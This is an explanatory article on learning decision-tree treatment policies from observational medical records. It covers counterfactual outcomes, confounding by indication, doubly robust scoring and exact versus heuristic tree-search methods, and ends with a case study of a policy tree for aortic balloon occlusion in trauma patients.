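# Decision-tree treatment policies learned from medical records, and how far to trust their predicted benefits

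## What is a treatment policy learned from medical records?

A treatment policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient based on recorded characteristics such as age, blood pressure or a laboratory result. "Operate on patients under 70 with a large tumor and give everyone else medication" is one example, and clinical guidelines contain many others. Committees of doctors usually write such rules, but over the past two decades statisticians, economists and computer scientists have developed ways to learn them from data. These methods use records of past patients, each containing the patient's characteristics, the treatment a doctor chose and the outcome. An algorithm then searches for the rule that it estimates would give such patients the best average outcome.

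Researchers often restrict the search for a treatment policy to short decision trees, called policy trees. A policy tree splits patients by one characteristic at a time, perhaps first by age and then by blood pressure, until each patient reaches an end point, or leaf, where everyone gets the same recommendation. Anyone can read the tree, but the predicted fall in deaths usually reported with it is harder to judge. That prediction depends on how patients would have fared on treatments they did not receive, which nobody observed.

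### Risk and benefit

Most prediction models in medicine estimate a risk, such as a patient's chance of dying within a month. A doctor may have an excellent estimate and still not know which treatment to choose. Suppose one patient has a 60 percent chance of dying on either of two drugs, while another has a 10 percent chance on one drug and a 4 percent chance on the other. A risk model correctly ranks the first patient as higher risk, but the choice of drug affects only the second patient's chance of dying.

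Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, draw the same distinction for diabetes. An ordinary model estimates the probability that a patient will develop the disease, whereas a doctor considering an antidiabetic drug needs to know how that probability would change if the patient took it. Changing one entry in the ordinary model and reading off the new risk does not give this answer. In their example, a model predicts diabetes from smoking and body mass index. If the analyst switches smoking to "no", body mass index stays the same in the model, although giving up smoking would change it too.

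A patient's risk affects how much they benefit from treatment. If a drug prevents one in five deaths at every level of risk, a patient with a 50 percent chance of dying gains 10 percentage points, and a patient with a 1 percent chance gains a fifth of a point. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* includes a comparison of two classes of blood-pressure drugs in three databases, in which patients at low risk of a heart attack gained almost nothing in absolute terms. But a drug's proportional effect can also differ between patients, and a risk score gives no information about those differences.

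### Counterfactual outcomes and policy value

Each patient has a possible outcome under each available treatment, but only the one for the treatment they receive actually happens. The others are called counterfactual outcomes. The table below shows five invented patients, two drugs (A and B), and a policy that recommends B to patients aged 70 or older and A to everyone else.

| Patient | Age | Drug received | Outcome on A | Outcome on B | Policy recommends |
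|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | A | died | ? | B |
| 2 | 76 | B | ? | survived | B |
| 3 | 74 | A | survived | ? | B |
| 4 | 58 | A | survived | ? | A |
| 5 | 49 | B | ? | died | A |

Two of the five patients died, a mortality of 40 percent. Patients 2 and 4 received the treatment the policy recommends, and both survived. Patients 1, 3 and 5 received a different treatment, so we don't know whether they would have survived under the policy. Between none and three of them would have died, which puts the policy's mortality between 0 and 60 percent. We therefore can't tell from these five records whether the policy would have done better than the doctors.

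The policy value is the average outcome if every patient were treated as the policy says. In symbols, V(π) = E[Y(π(X))], where X is a patient's characteristics, π(X) is the treatment the policy assigns to a patient with those characteristics, Y(a) is the outcome under treatment a, and E is the average over the population. When the outcome is death, a lower value is better; many papers instead measure survival or some other reward, so a higher value is better. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, regard policy value as the sensible target because no one can estimate the true effect of a treatment for every patient. A policy can be wrong about many patients and still be worth having if it improves average outcomes over current practice.

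The possible gain from a treatment policy depends on how differently patients respond. In the textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) invent 20 members of Zeus's family and list whether each would die with and without a heart transplant. Ten would die with the transplant and ten without it, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would save six of them and kill another six, so a policy that gave hearts only to the six it saves would cut deaths from ten to four. Real analysts can't identify this ideal policy because they never see both outcomes for the same patient. They can sometimes estimate the average effect within a group of similar patients, so the gain from a learned policy is limited by how well the recorded characteristics separate patients who would benefit from those who would be harmed.

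### When records can stand in for an experiment

In a randomized trial chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups of patients on each treatment (the arms of the trial) are alike apart from luck, and the outcomes in one arm can fill the empty cells of the other. In ordinary care doctors decide. Analysts of medical records therefore proceed as if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the doctors' choices had been random. According to Hernán and Robins, this is legitimate under three conditions:

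- Well-defined treatments: each treatment label in the records stands for a sufficiently precise course of action, the same one that the policy would recommend.
- No unrecorded common causes: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, nothing else that affects the outcome also influenced the choice of treatment.
- Overlap (also called positivity): patients of every kind had a real chance of receiving each treatment.

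Some authors, including Gutman and colleagues, also explicitly assume that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. This assumption fails most obviously with contagious diseases.

Overlap is the easiest condition to check. If doctors gave a transplant to every patient in critical condition, the records would contain no critical patients without one, and an analyst could discover this by counting. Counting works for one or two characteristics, but with dozens, almost every patient is unique, so the analyst has to estimate the propensity score, the probability that a patient with given characteristics received a given treatment. The reliability of the check then depends on the model used for that estimate.

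Whether a treatment is well defined depends on expert agreement, which data can inform but not replace. Hernán and Robins imagine a study of heart transplants by surgeons who have performed at least ten in the past five years, but the only available records come from surgeons who have performed between five and nine. The records therefore contain no example of the treatment being studied. They can still be useful if experts accept that a few more operations make no difference to survival. If nobody recorded the surgeons' experience, researchers could not detect the mismatch from the records.

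Analysts cannot test the records for unrecorded factors that affect both treatment and outcome. Such a test would compare how patients who got drug A fared on A with how patients who got drug B would have fared on A, and the second set of outcomes was never observed. If doctors prefer to transplant hearts into nonsmokers and the records omit smoking, recipients will do better partly because they do not smoke, and no calculation on the records will reveal this. Hernán and Robins give a set of 20 records from which the standard calculation finds that transplants have no effect. The same records are consistent with a beneficial transplant if other risk factors were more common among the recipients, and with a harmful one if they were rarer.

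Gutman and colleagues point out that the bias from a hidden common cause persists even in a sample of unlimited size, although later measuring the cause may reduce it. Recording more patient characteristics makes the condition more plausible but can never establish it. Kallus (2017) writes in *Recursive Partitioning for Personalization using Observational Data* that, to justify the condition in medicine, the electronic record would have to contain all the patient information that doctors used to prescribe, so that any remaining differences in prescribing came only from the habits of individual doctors and hospitals. But routinely collected data are often incomplete on disease severity, lifestyle, adherence to medication and socioeconomic circumstances, according to the guide *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*. Hernán and Robins themselves call the three conditions "often heroic".

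### Confounding by indication

The most common violation of the condition on common causes comes from good medical practice. Doctors give stronger treatments to sicker patients, who die more often whatever treatment they receive. The patient's health therefore affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and the resulting bias is called confounding by indication. An invented example with 1,000 patients illustrates this bias.

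| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 120 of 400 died (30%) | 40 of 100 died (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) |
| All patients | 125 of 500 died (25%) | 80 of 500 died (16%) |

Drug A is better for both severely and mildly ill patients. It looks much worse in the bottom row because four in five of the patients who received it were severely ill.

An analyst whose records include severity can correct the comparison. Half of the patients were severely ill, so if everyone had received A, mortality would have been the average of 30 and 5 percent, or 17.5 percent. If everyone had received B, it would have been the average of 40 and 10 percent, or 25 percent. The doctors used both drugs, and 205 of their 1,000 patients died, or 20.5 percent. These three mortality rates are policy values, and they rank the options correctly as long as severity was the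 only common cause of drug choice and death.

If the records omit severity, only the bottom row remains. An algorithm given only that row will recommend B for everyone and predict that mortality will fall from 20.5 to 16 percent, when it would actually rise to 25 percent. The predicted benefit and the real harm are both 4.5 percentage points, and nothing in the prediction reveals the error.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which can seem to cause heart attacks because doctors often prescribe it in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. Antidepressants can likewise seem to cause suicidal thoughts, because severe depression leads to both the thoughts and the prescription. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that unmeasured confounding can give an estimated treatment effect the wrong sign.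 It can also make a treatment look better than it is, as when transplant hearts are reserved for nonsmokers.

### Why researchers use records, and why they choose trees

An ideal randomized trial meets all three conditions by design, and it is the better source where it is feasible. Often it is not, and Hernán and Robins give heart transplants as an example. Donor hearts are scarce, and society prefers to give them to the patients most likely to benefit. Patients would know whether they had received a new heart, and those assigned to medication may refuse to go without one. Even a workable trial would take years, and doctors have to make decisions in the meantime. Kallus adds that experiments can be small, costly or dangerous, whereas electronic medical records can cover very many patients whom hospitals have treated anyway.

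Trials also tend to report an average effect, which doesn't show how the effect differs between patients. The scoping review *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* notes that even in strongly positive trials, some patients do not benefit and may still suffer side effects. Most trial reports look for such differences by comparing subgroups one characteristic at a time, such as men with women or people with diabetes with people without it. According to the review, this method is prone to both false alarms and missed effects. It also fits real patients poorly, since each of them belongs to many subgroups at once. Policy trees are appealing largely because they combine several characteristics in one rule, but an algorithm that tries many combinations can also produce chance findings.

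The simplest alternative to a tree is to fit a separate prediction model for each treatment and pick the treatment with the best prediction, which Kallus calls "regress and compare". To find out why such a system favors surgery for a particular patient, a doctor would have to examine every model. Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020), in *Optimal Policy Trees*, argue that transparency matters more for recommendations than for predictions, because a recommendation leads directly to action. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data*, want the people affected by decisions such as the allocation of donor organs to be able to audit the rule, and they prefer a model that is simple from the start to an opaque one explained afterwards. Small trees are also practical for people such as emergency medical staff, an example from Athey and Wager (2017) in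 *Efficient Policy Learning*, who may have to apply a policy in the field and can memorize a small tree.

Kallus fitted a policy tree for the blood thinner warfarin that uses body weight, several genetic variants, diabetes and one interacting drug to assign patients to a low, medium or high dose. A single tree is simpler than a model that pools hundreds of trees, but it is often less accurate. Much of the technical work on policy trees has tried to reduce that loss of accuracy.

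Kallus's personalization trees (2017) and the trees in Bertsimas, Dunn and Mundru's *Optimal Prescriptive Trees* (2019) use a single tree both to estimate the missing outcomes and to choose the recommendations. Athey and Wager separate the two tasks. They first compute a doubly robust score for each patient, an estimate that combines a model of outcomes with a model of how doctors chose treatments, and then search for the policy with the best average score. Zhou, Athey and Wager extended this approach to more than two treatments in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018). Optimal Policy Trees, the method and software of Amram, Dunn and Zhuo, uses these scores and improves the whole tree at once instead of split by split.

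## How is a policy tree fitted to past patients?

Optimal Policy Trees fits a policy tree in two stages. The first stage replaces the question marks in a table like the five-patient one above with estimates, so that every patient has a number for every treatment. The second stage searches for the short tree whose recommendations have the best total in that table. Nearly all the medical assumptions enter in the first stage. The second stage is a computing problem that can be solved perfectly even when the numbers in the table are wrong.

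### Scoring each patient under each treatment

Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020) build the table in three steps, which they take from earlier work on causal inference:

1. Fit a model of the doctors' choices, which gives each patient a propensity score for every treatment.
2. For each treatment, fit a model of the outcome to the patients who received it. Then use that model to predict the outcome of every patient, including those who received something else.
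3. Combine the two models into one doubly robust score for each patient and treatment.

For both kinds of model, they suggest random forests or boosting, which combine many decision trees. A doctor can read the final policy tree but not these models, and so cannot see why a leaf favors one drug.

A flexible model tends to reproduce its own training records. If the outcome model was trained on a patient who died, its prediction for that patient shifts toward death, and the difference between the observed and predicted outcomes is too small. Analysts therefore divide the patients into, say, five groups and make predictions for each group using models fitted to the other four. Amram and colleagues describe this procedure for the propensity scores. Zhou and colleagues apply it to both the propensity and outcome models, and their theoretical results depend on it.

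For the treatment that the patient received, the score is

score = (observed outcome − predicted outcome) / propensity score + predicted outcome

and for every other treatment it is the predicted outcome alone.

Suppose a patient had a 0.25 chance of receiving drug A, received it, and died, which counts as an outcome of 1. The outcome models predicted a risk of death of 0.30 on A and 0.20 on B. The patient's score is (1 − 0.30) / 0.25 + 0.30 = 3.1 under A and 0.20 under B. If the patient had survived, the score under A would have been (0 − 0.30) / 0.25 + 0.30 = −0.9.

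The values 3.1 and −0.9 fall outside the possible range for one person's risk because the prediction error is divided by 0.25. For every patient of this kind who received A, about three others received B, and nobody knows how those three would have fared on A. The one patient on A therefore represents four, and any error in the prediction for that patient is multiplied by four.

The extreme scores cancel out when averaged. Suppose 100 patients have identical characteristics, and 25 received A and 75 received B. The true risk of death on A is 0.40, so 10 of the 25 died, but the outcome model predicts 0.30. The 10 who died score 3.1 each, the 15 who survived on A score −0.9 each, and the 75 who received B score the predicted 0.30 each. The total is 31 − 13.5 + 22.5 = 40, or 0.40 per patient, which is the true risk, so the outcomes of the 25 patients on A have corrected the model's error for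 all 100.

The same calculation works if the outcome model is right and the propensity score is wrong. It fails if both are wrong:

| Predicted risk on A | Propensity score used | Average score under A (true risk 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (too low) | 0.25 (correct) | 0.40 |
| 0.40 (correct) | 0.50 (too high) | 0.40 |
| 0.30 (too low) | 0.50 (too high) | 0.35 |

This is why statisticians call the score doubly robust. Even in the bottom row, the average is off by only 0.05, half the outcome model's error, because the errors of the two models multiply. But both models use only recorded characteristics, so a cause missing from the records can make both wrong.

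Zhou and colleagues proved a bound on a learned policy's regret, the gap in value between it and the best policy of the allowed kind, such as the best tree of a given depth. With doubly robust scores, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients, so four times as many patients halve it. This holds even if the errors of the outcome and propensity models each shrink more slowly, provided the product of the errors shrinks fast enough. If both errors shrink only in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), the bound for a method that relies on propensity scores alone shrinks at that slower rate too, and halving it takes sixteen times as many patients. The bound also increases with tree depth. With ten characteristics and three treatments, it increases by about half for each level added to a small tree.

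The correction adds noise. The patient who died would have scored 35.3 under A if the propensity score had been 0.02 instead of 0.25. Jo and colleagues note that doubly robust estimates usually vary less than estimates based on propensity scores alone, but more than those based on outcome predictions alone.

When the decision concerns a dose, Amram and colleagues drop the correction. They fit one model that predicts the outcome from the patient's characteristics and the dose, and enter its predictions for a set of candidate doses directly into the table. These estimates are not doubly robust, so nothing in the table corrects for errors in the outcome model.

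### Choosing the treatment for a leaf

Once the table is complete, the algorithm can find the recommendation for any group of patients by adding up their scores under each treatment and taking the treatment with the lowest total, since a low score means few deaths. Here is an invented leaf containing the patient from the worked example and three others.

| Patient | Drug received | Outcome | Score under A | Score under B |
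|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | died | 3.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | B | survived | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| 3 | B | died | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 4 | A | survived | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | 3.55 | 1.48 |

The leaf recommends B. If patient 1 had survived, the total under A would have been −0.45 and the leaf would have recommended A. Real leaves hold many more patients, but those given a treatment unusual for them still get extra weight.

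The sum of the winning totals over all leaves estimates how many patients would have died if doctors had followed the tree, and the search tries to make that number as small as possible. If a patient's scores for three drugs are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.60, a leaf that recommends the second drug adds 0.02 more to the total than the best drug would, while a leaf that recommends the third adds 0.50 more. An ordinary classification tree, which only tries to predict the best drug for each patient, would count the two mistakes as equally bad.

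### Searching for the splits

A tree's depth is the largest number of splits between the top and a leaf, so a tree of depth 2 has up to three splits and four leaves. Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many to compare. With 2,000 patients and ten continuous measurements, there are almost 20,000 ways to make the first split, and each leaves two groups that need splits of their own.

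The traditional shortcut is a greedy search, which picks the split that helps most at that step, fixes it, and repeats the process in each resulting group. It is fast but can miss splits that help only in combination. Suppose a drug helps young women and old men and harms everyone else. Splitting by age alone puts equal numbers of helped and harmed patients on each side, and so does splitting by sex alone. A greedy search finds no benefit in either split and may stop, although the two together would completely separate the patients the drug helps from those it harms.

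An exhaustive search avoids this mistake by considering every possible tree of a given depth. Zhou and colleagues can keep the search manageable because, after the first split, the best subtree for the patients on the left does not depend on the patients on the right. For each possible first split, their algorithm finds the best subtree on each side separately and adds the two totals. At the bottom level it only has to add up scores, as in the leaf above. The resulting tree is guaranteed to have the lowest total of any tree of that depth.

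Zhou, Athey and Wager's method is available in the R package policytree. RDocumentation's *policytree* (2026) describes the resulting trees as shallow and "globally (or close to) optimal". The package offers both an exact and a hybrid search, and users can speed up the exact search by skipping some possible thresholds.

Those approximations exist because exhaustive search slows down quickly. *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources* (2024) gives a running time that grows with the number of patients and the number of characteristics, each raised to the power of the depth. With twice as many patients, the search therefore takes about four times as long at depth 2 and eight times as long at depth 3. Timings in *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues, 2025) fit this pattern. With ten continuous characteristics and three treatments,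 policytree took 11.5 minutes to find the best tree of depth 3 for 500 patients, 1.5 hours for 1,000 and 12 hours for 2,000. At depth 2, it took under four seconds for 2,000 patients.

Cussens and colleagues wrote a faster exact search, fastpolicytree, which returns trees with identical totals. It saves time mainly by skipping splits that it can prove will not beat the best tree found so far. Suppose it has found the best subtrees for a split that sends patients up to age 60 to the left, and next considers age 61. Only the patients aged 61 change sides, so the total can rise by at most the sum of the gaps between those patients' highest and lowest scores. If that rise would not be enough to beat the best tree, the algorithm skips the split. It also stores results for reuse, since splitting by age and then by blood pressure isolates the same group as splitting by blood pressure and then by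 age.

The 12-hour problem took fastpolicytree 14 minutes. The gain was larger for yes-or-no characteristics. With 10,000 patients, 60 such characteristics and two treatments, fastpolicytree cut the time for a depth-3 search from 41 minutes to 5.5 seconds. Cussens and colleagues also compared their program with policytree set to consider only every tenth threshold. This shortcut slightly reduced accuracy with 1,000 patients but caused no measurable loss with 10,000 or more. Fastpolicytree was still faster, taking 11.6 hours rather than 43.5 on 100,000 patients with 30 characteristics and 20 treatments.

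Mixed-integer optimization is another exact method for finding the best tree. The analyst describes the tree with variables that can only be 0 or 1, such as "the first split uses age" or "this patient ends up in leaf 3", and writes constraints that keep the variables consistent with each other. A general-purpose solver then searches for the best combination. It also keeps a bound on how good any remaining solution could be, so even an unfinished run gives a limit on how far the current tree might be from the best one. Zhou and colleagues found this approach slow. It took three hours on a laptop to solve a problem with 500 patients, ten characteristics, three treatments and two levels of splits, while their exhaustive search solved one with 1,000 patients in less than a second.

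Jo and colleagues made the approach more practical by treating patients with identical characteristics as a single unit, which requires first sorting continuous measurements into a few ranges. On 3,000 patients, their doubly robust version took just under five minutes at depth 2, compared with about two seconds for policytree. At depths 3 and 4 it did not finish within the four-hour limit, leaving average gaps of 8 and 6 percent between the best tree found and the upper bound on how well any tree could perform.

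The slower method lets a hospital add constraints, such as a cap on the share of patients who receive a scarce treatment or a requirement that two groups of patients have similar predicted outcomes. Jo and colleagues found that their unconstrained trees for warfarin gave White patients the right dose less often than other patients, by 4 to 8 percentage points at the median. A constraint on predicted outcomes could close most of that gap, but it can't guarantee equal results in practice because it applies only to predictions.

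Optimal Policy Trees uses coordinate descent. The algorithm starts with a complete tree, changes one split at a time while holding the others fixed, and recalculates the best treatment in every leaf after each change. It keeps the changes that lower the total and stops when no further change helps. Jo and colleagues describe the same routine in the earlier trees of Bertsimas, Dunn and Mundru, and add that it restarts from many random trees and returns the best result. Because every split can change after later ones are in place, the routine can avoid some of the mistakes a greedy search makes. But it can still stop at a tree that no single change improves, even though a different combination of splits would be better. Repeated starts make this less likely but don't rule it out. In exchange, the method can fit deeper trees. On 5,000 synthetic patients, with trees up to depth 5 and as many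 as 36 treatment options, the whole procedure took minutes.

The times in this table come from different computers and datasets, so only the large differences mean much.

| Search method | What it guarantees about the total score | Depth and running time |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing beyond the best next split | Any depth, fast |
| Exhaustive (policytree) | Lowest total of any tree of that depth | 2,000 patients: 3.6 seconds at depth 2, 12 hours at depth 3 |
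| Faster exact search (fastpolicytree) | Same as policytree | 2,000 patients: 0.6 seconds at depth 2, 14 minutes at depth 3 |
| Mixed-integer optimization (Jo and colleagues) | Lowest total on grouped measurements if the solver finishes, otherwise a limit on the shortfall | 3,000 patients: 5 minutes at depth 2, unfinished after 4 hours at depth 3 |
| Coordinate descent (Optimal Policy Trees) | No change to a single split lowers the total | 5,000 patients: minutes at depths up to 5 |

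### Settings that keep the tree small

If the search only minimized the total, it would keep splitting until almost every patient had their own leaf, and the tree would fit the noise in individual scores. Optimal Policy Trees uses three settings to prevent this.

The maximum depth limits the number of questions between the top of the tree and a recommendation. The algorithm minimizes the total score plus α times the number of splits, where α is the complexity parameter. With α = 5, it keeps a split only if the split lowers the estimated number of deaths among the training patients by more than five. The minimum leaf size is the smallest number of patients a leaf may contain.

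Amram and colleagues regard the depth and α as the most important settings and choose them by validation. They hold back some of the training records, fit trees with different settings to the rest, and keep the settings that give the best total score on the records held back. The scores are still estimates, so validation can show that a tree has fitted noise but not that the scores share a bias.

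Every patient in a leaf counts toward the minimum leaf size, whatever treatment they received. A leaf of 200 patients meets a minimum of 100 even if only three of them received the drug the leaf recommends. Kallus's original formulation for personalization trees was stricter and set a minimum for each treatment.

### Trees that estimate and recommend in one step

Kallus's personalization trees and the Optimal Prescriptive Trees of Bertsimas and colleagues compare the outcomes of patients who received different treatments within each leaf and recommend the treatment with the best average outcome, so they need no table of scores. Optimal Prescriptive Trees can also fit a linear model in each leaf instead of taking an average, and they are trained to estimate outcomes accurately as well as to recommend good treatments.

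The simple comparison is valid only if, within each leaf, the choice of treatment did not depend on patients' characteristics. This is automatically true in a randomized trial. With medical records, the tree must divide patients finely enough that everyone in a leaf had the same chance of receiving a given treatment. Jo and colleagues point out that the search covers many trees that don't meet this condition, and may select one because its biased comparison looks good.

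Their first counterexample has two recorded characteristics. One says whether the patient is sick or healthy, and the other is pure noise, like the toss of a coin. Half the patients are sick. Doctors treated 90 percent of the sick patients and 10 percent of the healthy ones. Outcomes run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.0 | 0.8 |
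| Sick | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The best policy treats only the sick, and its value is 0.6, the average of 1.0 for the healthy and 0.2 for the sick. A tree with a single split on sickness expresses this policy, but Kallus's method rejects that tree. When the method splits on the coin toss instead, each leaf contains both sick and healthy patients. The untreated patients in each leaf were mostly healthy and average 0.9, while the treated patients were mostly sick and average 0.26. The method therefore recommends treating nobody and estimates the value of that policy at 0.9. That policy's real value is 0.5, lower than the 0.6 of the rejected tree.

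This is confounding by indication, even though the records include how sick each patient was. The tree could have split on sickness, but splitting on something else scored higher on the objective. Even infinitely many patients would not fix this, because Jo and colleagues' calculation used exact averages rather than sample estimates.

The method of Bertsimas and colleagues penalizes trees whose leaves contain widely varying outcomes among patients on the same treatment. With a strong enough penalty, it finds the right tree in this example. Jo and colleagues then replaced the coin toss with a characteristic that adds 1 to a patient's outcome with or without treatment, so it still has no bearing on who should receive treatment. A tree that splits on this characteristic has a real value of 1.0 but an estimated value of 1.4, against an estimate of 1.1 for the correct tree. The split now also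 reduces the variation within leaves, so the penalty makes the wrong tree score even better, and no adjustment of its strength fixes the problem.

Doubly robust scores avoid both errors. In the first example, the average score for a group defined by the coin toss is 0.5 with or without treatment, because the propensity scores account for the doctors' preference for treating the sick. The split on sickness then has the highest value, 0.6.

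One-step trees also grow large, because their splits have to both sharpen the outcome estimates and separate patients who need different treatments. This makes it hard for a reader to tell which splits matter for the recommendation. On diabetes records from Boston Medical Center, Amram and colleagues' tree had 10 leaves, while the best Optimal Prescriptive Tree needed 21 to reach a similar estimated result.

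### Tests on synthetic patients

In synthetic data the researchers invent the rule that produces the outcomes, so they know how each patient would fare on every treatment and can measure a policy's true value.

Amram and colleagues gave each synthetic patient ten characteristics, five continuous and five yes-or-no. A baseline function determined how the patient would do in general, and an effect function determined how much difference the treatment made. Patients who would do worse without treatment were more likely to receive it. The researchers fitted each method to between 100 and 5,000 patients and measured its regret on 60,000 new ones. They repeated each of seven experiments 100 times.

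The results depended mostly on the shape of the effect function. In one experiment, five characteristics influenced the baseline, but the effect changed only at one threshold of one characteristic. Policy trees quickly reached zero regret, while one-step trees improved much more slowly because they also had to learn the baseline. When the effect was a sum of five characteristics, coordinate descent did clearly better than a greedy search, but methods that pool many trees learned faster than either. When the effect was quadratic, every kind of single tree leveled off at a regret above zero, and the pooled methods did much better. One-step trees had a slight advantage in the experiment with no baseline.

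The gap between one-step trees and policy trees widened when treatments included doses. In an experiment with two drugs at six dose levels each, the one-step trees had to divide their patients among 36 combinations. In the harder of two such experiments, their regret stayed between 8 and 10 at every sample size, while policy trees performed about as well as the pooled models.

These are favorable conditions for any method that learns from records. The doctors' choices depended only on recorded characteristics, most patients had a reasonable chance of either treatment, and the random noise in the outcomes was small compared with the differences between patients. Death is a much noisier outcome, because even a perfect model can only assign a patient a risk, such as 30 percent, and the patient then either dies or doesn't. The experiments are good evidence about which search and which scoring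 method make better use of clean data, but they provide little evidence about how often a hospital's records are clean enough.

Jo and colleagues ran two experiments that varied how well doctors had chosen past treatments. The first used 500 training patients, two continuous characteristics, and a treatment that helps exactly when the first characteristic is above zero. The chance that a past patient had received the better treatment ranged from 10 to 90 percent, where 50 percent corresponds to a randomized trial. The second used real patients' characteristics from an international warfarin dataset, with 3,000 patients for training and 1,386 for testing. A published dosing formula, plus a little noise, determined which of three dose ranges was right for each patient. The past doses were either random or came from the same formula with its coefficients changed by up to 6 or 11 percent.

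The table shows the percentage of new patients to whom each method gave the right treatment, averaged over these settings.

| Method | First experiment (depth 1) | Warfarin (depth 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust scores, mixed-integer optimization | 75 | 80 |
| Doubly robust scores, policytree | 75 | 81 |
| Kallus's one-step tree | 60 | 62 |
| One-step tree of Bertsimas and colleagues | 58 | 57 |
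| Best separate outcome models, no tree | 77 | 84 |

The one-step trees did worse when past doctors had chosen treatments well, which the averages don't show. With randomized treatment in the first experiment, they chose correctly for about 70 percent of patients. When past doctors had chosen well for 75 or 90 percent of patients, they dropped to about 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. With informed warfarin dosing, they averaged 51 and 48 percent, while giving everyone the lowest dose would have been right for 63 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bertsimas and colleagues. Their original program was not available, so Jo and colleagues wrote a mixed-integer version, which usually ran out of time on the warfarin data before finding its best tree.

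The first experiment also tested double robustness. A poor outcome model used alone led to the right treatment for 53 percent of patients. Combining it with a good propensity model raised this to 74 percent, nearly as high as with two good models. With two poor models, the figure was 67 percent.

A policy tree can recommend good treatments even when the estimate of its value is inaccurate. Under the altered warfarin formula, many patients had an extremely low estimated chance of receiving certain doses. Jo and colleagues found that in this setting, doubly robust estimates of average outcomes were less accurate than plain model predictions, even though the doubly robust trees gave better recommendations.

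### What "optimal" means

Jo and colleagues call a tree optimal in-sample if one can prove that no other tree gives better expected outcomes for the training patients, and optimal out-of-sample if the same holds for the whole population. A search algorithm can prove only that no tree of the allowed depth has a better total of estimated scores. An exhaustive search proves this, as does a mixed-integer optimization run to completion. Optimal Policy Trees, despite its name, uses coordinate descent, which does not.

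Showing that the tree with the best total also gives the best outcomes takes further assumptions. In the published version of their work, Jo and colleagues guarantee that their trees converge to an out-of-sample optimum as the number of records tends to infinity. They assume that the records contain every common cause of treatment and outcome, that overlap holds, and that the data are discrete. For the doubly robust version, at least one of the two models must also converge to the truth. The guarantee doesn't establish how close a tree fitted to a few thousand patients will be to that optimum. The optimum is also only the best tree of a given depth, which can fall well short of the best policy when the benefit of treatment changes gradually with several measurements.

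A tree with a better total on the training patients can choose worse treatments for new ones. In the warfarin experiment, policytree could split at any value of age, height or weight, while the mixed-integer method had only five ranges for each. This usually gave policytree the better result on the training patients. But in the setting with the largest changes to the dosing formula, its trees chose the right dose for 73 percent of new patients, compared with 76 percent for the mixed-integer trees. Jo and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting.

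A more exact search does not correct bias in the scores. In the earlier example of drugs A and B, where the records omit severity, an exact method would recommend the worse drug to everyone and prove that no other tree has a lower total score.

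## What happens when doctors chose the treatment for reasons the records miss?

Trauma surgeons disagree about using resuscitative endovascular balloon occlusion of the aorta, or REBOA, for patients who are bleeding heavily inside the torso. A doctor threads a balloon through an artery in the groin into the aorta, the body's main artery, and inflates it. This cuts off blood flow to the lower body, slowing the bleeding and keeping the heart and brain supplied until a surgeon can repair the damage. But a failed attempt delays surgery, insertion can damage blood vessels, and the tissue below the balloon can die from lack of blood (Jansen, Cochran and colleagues, 2022, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of resuscitative endovascular balloon occlusion of the aorta*).

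The balloon is one of the few treatments for which a policy tree fitted to records of its use can be compared with a separate randomized trial.

### The tree and its predicted benefit

Bokenkamp, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Improve the Appropriate Use and Decrease the Misuse of REBOA?*, used Optimal Policy Trees to recommend for or against the balloon. They selected 100,615 patients with a blunt injury and shock from blood loss from the American College of Surgeons' trauma database for 2010 to 2019. To qualify, a patient needed a systolic blood pressure of 90 or lower on arrival, or at least four units of red blood cells in the first four hours. Only 803 patients (0.8 percent) received the balloon within four hours of arrival. Of those, 46.9 percent died within 24 hours, compared with 20.9 percent of the other 99,812 patients.

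The researchers computed doubly robust scores with random forests, fitted the tree to half of the patients and evaluated it on the other half. The table shows six of the tree's ten leaves. The other four contain patients with no pulse and a collapsed lung, whose mortality ranged from 82 to 92 percent. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures consciousness from 3 (no response) to 15 (normal).

| Patients in the leaf | Recommendation | 24-hour mortality under the doctors' choices | Predicted mortality under the tree |
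|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse, measurable blood pressure | No balloon | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| Pulse, no measurable blood pressure, coma score 5 or more | No balloon | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| Pulse, no measurable blood pressure, coma score below 5 | Balloon | 74.0% | 68.5% |
| No pulse, coma score 6 or more | No balloon | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| No pulse, coma score below 6, blood pressure 68 or more | No balloon | 71.9% | 71.8% |
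| No pulse, coma score below 6, blood pressure below 68 | Balloon | 95.9% | 87.9% |

In these leaves, the tree reserves the balloon for patients who are close to death. The largest predicted benefit in the study is among patients who had received the balloon. Bokenkamp and colleagues predict that following the tree would cut their 24-hour mortality from 47 to 29 percent. All of that 18-percentage-point fall comes from patients whom the tree would have treated without a balloon. The researchers conclude that trauma teams may have overused the device. The predicted fall is 0.8 points among patients who had not received the balloon, and 0.9 points among all patients.

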